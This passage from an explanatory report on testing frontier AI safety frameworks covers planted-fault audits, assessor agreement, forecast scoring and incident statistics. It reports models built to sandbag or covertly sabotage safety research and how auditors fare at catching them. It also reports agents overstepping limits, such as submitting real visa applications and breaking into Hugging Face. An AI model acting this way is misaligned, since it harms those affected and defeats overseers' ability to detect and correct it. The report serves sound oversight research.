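| Measure the effect | Compare incident rates as developers adopt a rule at different dates | Incident records and amounts of use, held by developers | A large enough study finds that incidents fall no faster where the rule applies |
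| Check past problems | Count repeats of a known failure after a developer changes its framework to prevent it | Investigations and records of changes, held by developers and sometimes by victims or regulators | The failure returns as often as before |

### Planting faults in models

Someone who audits a real model usually can't tell what the audit missed. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* names this as one of two major challenges for audits of a model's aims. If researchers plant a fault in a model themselves, they know what the audit should find and can count how often auditors find it.

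*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could spot models that hide their abilities. A model that hid its abilities on a weapons test might seem to be below a capability threshold it had already crossed. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team examined all five for 160 person-hours and classified only one correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. After another 80 hours, in which it could also retrain the models, it classified two correctly.

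Training on a single correct answer did work, restoring full performance in models that were hiding their abilities. It sometimes also improved models that weren't hiding anything, so it was better at removing the problem than at detecting it. A developer could still add this step before its capability tests without knowing which models are hiding something, although Taylor and colleagues warn that real cases may be harder to undo than a password lock.

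Anthropic's auditors did much better on an easier task. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to conceal it. A human auditor had two hours and about 2,100 transcripts from an automated auditing agent. He identified all three saboteurs and cleared two harmless models. On its own, the automated agent flagged only one saboteur, because it lost clear evidence against the other two when summarising thousands of transcripts. Three saboteurs is a small sample, and an auditor who catches only 37% of such models would still catch all three about one time in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

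*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) included enough models to estimate a detection rate. Its 56 models were each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, though a stronger investigator might find more.

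Some tools that produced good evidence when researchers tested them separately did not help the investigator. It used them too little, could not pick out the useful results, or failed to draw the right conclusion from them. Graydon and Holloway had warned that the value of a standard may not depend only on the value of its parts. In addition to testing each tool, a developer should therefore test its whole assessment procedure with the people and AI systems that will carry it out.

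The detection rate also depends on how researchers plant the fault. The best tool in *AuditBench* succeeded in 87% of attempts on models trained on written descriptions of their behaviour and given the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing it. It helped much less with models trained on examples of the behaviour. Similarly, *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that auditors detected a planted bias more often when the model put it into words more readily (a correlation of 0.79). A developer could make its tests look excellent by planting only easy faults, so outsiders should plant the faults and use several methods to do it.

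The lowest detection rate comes from a test of auditing safety research, which matters more as AI does more of that research. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a human expert played a dishonest AI researcher and produced 10 honest studies and 12 sabotaged ones. Twenty-five auditors did 104 audits of up to 90 minutes each. They rated a sabotaged study as more suspicious than an honest one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and fully identified a planted flaw in only 17% of the cases where they could have. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 73% and 32%, but the sample was too small to be sure it was better than the humans.

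False alarms make such audits even harder to use. At one level of suspicion, the human auditors flagged 51% of sabotaged studies and 31% of honest ones. If 10 of 1,000 studies were sabotaged, auditors flagging at those rates would catch about 5 and wrongly flag about 307 honest ones.

A framework could clearly fail a test that uses planted cases. For example, its safety argument might assume that evaluators catch 90% of models with a certain dangerous aim. If evaluators caught 29 realistic planted cases in a row, that would support the figure with 95% confidence (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05), while missing ten out of 20 would almost rule it out.

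Developers could test their operations in the same way. They could switch off a filter on a test copy of a service, with no real users, and record how long staff take to notice. A real gap of this kind at Anthropic lasted eleven months.

### Whether assessors agree

Frameworks leave many important decisions to judgement, such as whether there is a strong enough argument that a risk is low. If competent assessors reach different verdicts on the same evidence, the outcome depends on who does the assessment. Researchers could test for this by giving ten assessors the same full risk report and supporting evidence, keeping them apart, and asking each whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are adequate.

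The percentage of cases on which assessors agree can be misleading. Suppose two assessors each judge 100 risk reports and reject ten. If they chose at random, they would still agree on about 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two assessors each reject ten of the 100 reports, but only three of the same ones, they both approve 83 and so agree on 86. Kappa is then only 0.22, on a scale where 0 means the agreement expected by chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

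Nobody seems to have run such a study on a framework. Stelling and colleagues revised their framework scores together until few disagreements remained, so we can't tell from the scores how often independent graders would agree. They published their reasons for all 780 scores, and another team could grade the same texts without looking at those scores or reasons. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) came with one internal review and one from METR. These reviews are closer to a test of judgement, but both reviewers were responding to a conclusion Anthropic had already reached.

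Poor agreement among assessors would count against a framework, but assessors could agree and still be wrong. Shenoy and colleagues had three to six people audit each study, and for 16 of the 33 planted flaws, none of the auditors found even part of the problem. Mixing planted cases with real ones would let researchers measure both agreement and accuracy.

Researchers could also adapt McDermid's proposal to compare the higher and lower levels of a standard. Testers would spend equal time attacking the safeguards required below a capability threshold and the stronger ones required above it. If they defeat both equally often, the stronger safeguards probably add little protection against similar attackers.

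### Scoring forecasts

A developer that releases a model implicitly predicts that its safeguards will be good enough. These predictions are often too vague to check. Bowman and colleagues, for example, described one catastrophic risk as "very low, but not fully negligible", and almost nothing short of a catastrophe could show that this was wrong.

To make its judgement testable, a developer could give an outsider a list of specific predictions before each release. One might be a 5% chance that somebody gets past the biological weapons filter within two months. The outsider would later score each prediction with the Brier score:

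score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The Brier score measures forecast accuracy as the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a developer makes 20 forecasts of 5% and four of the events happen. Its score is 0.18, whereas forecasts of 20% would have scored 0.16. If the true probability were 5% each time, four or more events would happen only about one time in 60. Unless one cause produced several of the events, the developer is probably underestimating the danger, and any release decisions based on its forecasts are in doubt.

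The scores could change as more incidents come to light. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that in October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents that it rated "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed until months after they happened. If someone had scored OpenAI's forecasts after two months, the forecasts could have looked better than they were. The outsider would need to keep updating the scores and search for incidents independently.

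### Incident rates when developers adopt a rule at different dates

Good forecasts would show that a developer understands its risks, but researchers would still have to test whether the framework reduces them. Comparing developers with and without frameworks would mix any benefit with selection effects. Studying one rule that several developers adopt at different times is easier.

Suppose two developers adopt a rule that nobody may switch off a safeguard without a colleague's approval. Developer A starts in the second half-year and Developer B in the third:

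| Incidents per million tasks | First half-year: no rule | Second: rule at A only | Third: rule at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 10.0 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Developer B | 12.0 | 9.6 | 6.5 |

In the second half-year, after A adopted the rule, its incident rate fell by 40%. The rate at B, which had not yet adopted the rule, also fell by 20%, perhaps because models were improving everywhere. Adjusting for B's fall suggests that the rule cut A's incidents by 25% (0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75). When B later adopted the rule, its rate fell by 32% and A's by 10%, which again suggests a cut of about 25% (0.68 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.76). A new safety manager at A could explain the first result, but is unlikely to explain both.

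Better reporting could spoil the comparison by making incidents seem to increase. In September 2026, OpenAI published six incident reports, its first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A rise in published incidents after that date could mean that OpenAI was finding and disclosing more of them.

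Planted faults could help here too. In the earlier example, one developer published 12 incidents and the other published three. Drills with planted faults could have shown that the first noticed and published 60% of its incidents and the second 10%. Dividing the published counts by those shares would have given the true numbers, 20 and 30. This works only if staff notice and report planted faults about as often as real incidents. Researchers could also run the same detection software over old and new logs, if the developer has kept the old ones.

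### How many incidents a study needs

Suppose researchers compare two groups with the same amount of use, one with the rule and one without, and incidents happen independently. They want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which statisticians call 80% power. They also want only a 5% chance of reporting an effect, in either direction, if the rule does nothing. If the rule multiplies the incident rate by *r*, the number of incidents they need across both groups is roughly:

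total incidents = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + *r*)² ÷ (*r* × (ln *r*)²)

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false findings and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

| Fall in the incident rate | *r* | Incidents needed across both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | about 2,800 |
| 20% | 0.8 | about 640 |
| 30% | 0.7 | about 255 |
| 50% | 0.5 | about 75 |

To detect a 20% fall, researchers would need about 640 incidents in total, 355 without the rule and 285 with it. If developers together published ten comparable incidents a month, collecting that many would take more than five years, but collecting the 75 needed to detect a halving would take less than eight months. So a study based on published reports might detect a halving but would probably miss a modest benefit. Developers' own logs should contain many more events, including minor ones such as attempts that a safeguard blocked.

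These are minimum numbers. A study that compares changes at two developers, as in the example above, needs about four times as many incidents, or roughly 2,500 to detect a 20% fall, because all four counts in the comparison are uncertain.

A single cause can also produce many incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Because these 20 incidents share one cause, they provide little more evidence than a single incident. If every cause produced 20 incidents, researchers would need 20 times as many incidents as they would if each had a separate cause.

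Even a very large number of incidents cannot fully make up for having so few developers. If a regulator drew lots to decide the order in which four developers adopted a rule, there would be 24 possible orders. Even if the rule had no effect, there would be a one in 24 chance that the incident rates fitted the actual order best. That is about 4%, just below the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. With three developers, the chance would be one in six.

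### From minor incidents to catastrophes

By the same calculation, showing that frameworks halve the number of catastrophes would require observing about 75 of them. Researchers have to study minor incidents instead and ask whether the results also apply to catastrophes.

As with workplace injuries and explosions, findings about minor incidents are most likely to apply to disasters when the same safeguard prevents both. The visa applications did no serious harm, but either the model mistook a real website for part of an exercise, or the difference did not affect what it did. A model with access to more dangerous systems could cause a disaster in the same way, so a rule that keeps models away from real systems during tests should help prevent both minor incidents and disasters.

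The safeguard also has to work about as well when more is at stake. A filter that stops 99% of casual requests for weapons instructions may stop a much smaller share of requests from a skilled group that spends months trying to get around it. A model that acts to avoid detection might behave well in minor matters and misbehave only when it could gain a lot. If regulators reward developers for low incident counts, developers may concentrate on the incidents that are easiest to prevent.

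Researchers can partly check whether a rule that reduces minor incidents also reduces catastrophes by grouping incidents by severity. If the rule cuts trivial incidents by 40%, moderate ones by 38% and serious ones by 35%, an effect on catastrophes is more plausible. If the reductions are 40%, 20% and 2%, the trend suggests that the rule doesn't reduce catastrophes. But there would be fewer serious incidents to count, and even a steady trend might not continue to events far worse than any in the data.

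### Whether past problems come back

After an incident, a developer can change its framework and watch for repeats. The rarer the failure was, the longer this takes to show whether the change worked. If a failure happened ten times a year and use stays the same, six months without one is good evidence that the change worked, because the chance of such a gap would be less than 1% (e⁻⁵) if the change had done nothing. If the failure happened only once a year, there would be a 37% chance of a full year without a repeat even if the change had done nothing.

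Developers could also turn each incident into a permanent test. For example, they could give every new model a practice form that fails to load and an imitation of the real website, then count how often it submits the form there. New models may recognise the test, so developers would also have to check records of real use.

After a problem is reported at one developer, researchers could record how soon each of the others checks for it, and whether it later appears there. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. A framework that never leads its developer to make such checks would miss an obvious chance to prevent harm.

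Graydon and Holloway point out that this strategy can miss side effects. Cutting off all internet access during tests would stop models from submitting real visa forms, but it might make the tests less realistic and so worse at revealing other dangers.

### Audits and incident reports that could supply the data

Developers hold most of the data for these studies, and new laws will make some of it available. In July 2026, Illinois passed the first American state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to have a yearly audit from 2028. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment may not depend on the result. The developer must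 also publish a redacted version of the auditor's report.

These audits could give researchers a more reliable record of which developers followed which rules. They will provide less evidence about whether the rules work because, as NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) explains, they confirm that companies comply with their own standards.

The law would also help with changing definitions. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers' commitments had weakened over time, and that outsiders can't easily tell sensible revisions from lower standards without a record of the changes and the reasons for them. In Illinois, developers will have to publish any material change to their framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Researchers could then date each rule more accurately, but they would still have to reclassify old incidents whenever a developer changed its definition of an incident.

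*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes audits that go beyond checking compliance. Auditors would use confidential information to examine a company's safety claims and practices, and would report their confidence on a four-level scale. The first level matches current best practice. The second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, relies less on the company's own statements. The top two are not yet feasible. Findings would expire when their main assumptions no longer held, because a change to a model can make an audit misleading within days or weeks.

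Brundage and colleagues also want a body that oversees the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. This body would be well placed to run the planted-fault and agreement studies by giving several auditors the same case without telling them what it contains. A draft federal bill would have the US government license and oversee auditing organisations, according to DLA Piper (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive has endorsed a plan for mandatory outside reviews.

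Incident-reporting laws will collect reports of a few severe incidents, but statistical studies need hundreds of minor ones. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours in Illinois and New York and within 15 days in California, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois definition mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic harm, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. The visa applications would almost certainly not count. California officials said that even the Hugging Face break-in fell below their state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

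Most researchers won't see the individual reports either. Illinois exempts them from freedom of information requests, and its first summary of anonymised totals is not due until January 2029. European authorities learned of the Hugging Face break-in from OpenAI, but GovAI points out that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation.

Federal reporting could eventually cover more. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, a White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put an official in charge of designing the process, Hoefer reports. If the process covers minor incidents and uses one definition for every developer, it could provide much of the data needed for a comparison. But if it starts partway through a study, researchers will have to separate its effect on how many incidents are reported from any change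 in how many occur.

Developers may also keep incidents quiet. In September 2026, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). The European code of practice tries to make reporting less risky by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

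Graydon and Holloway suggest that companies could give their data to a trusted broker, which would combine and anonymise them for researchers. There are only about a dozen frontier developers, so readers might still recognise a company from its size or the date it adopted a rule. The broker could avoid this by doing the comparison itself, using a method everyone had agreed on beforehand, and publishing only the overall result.
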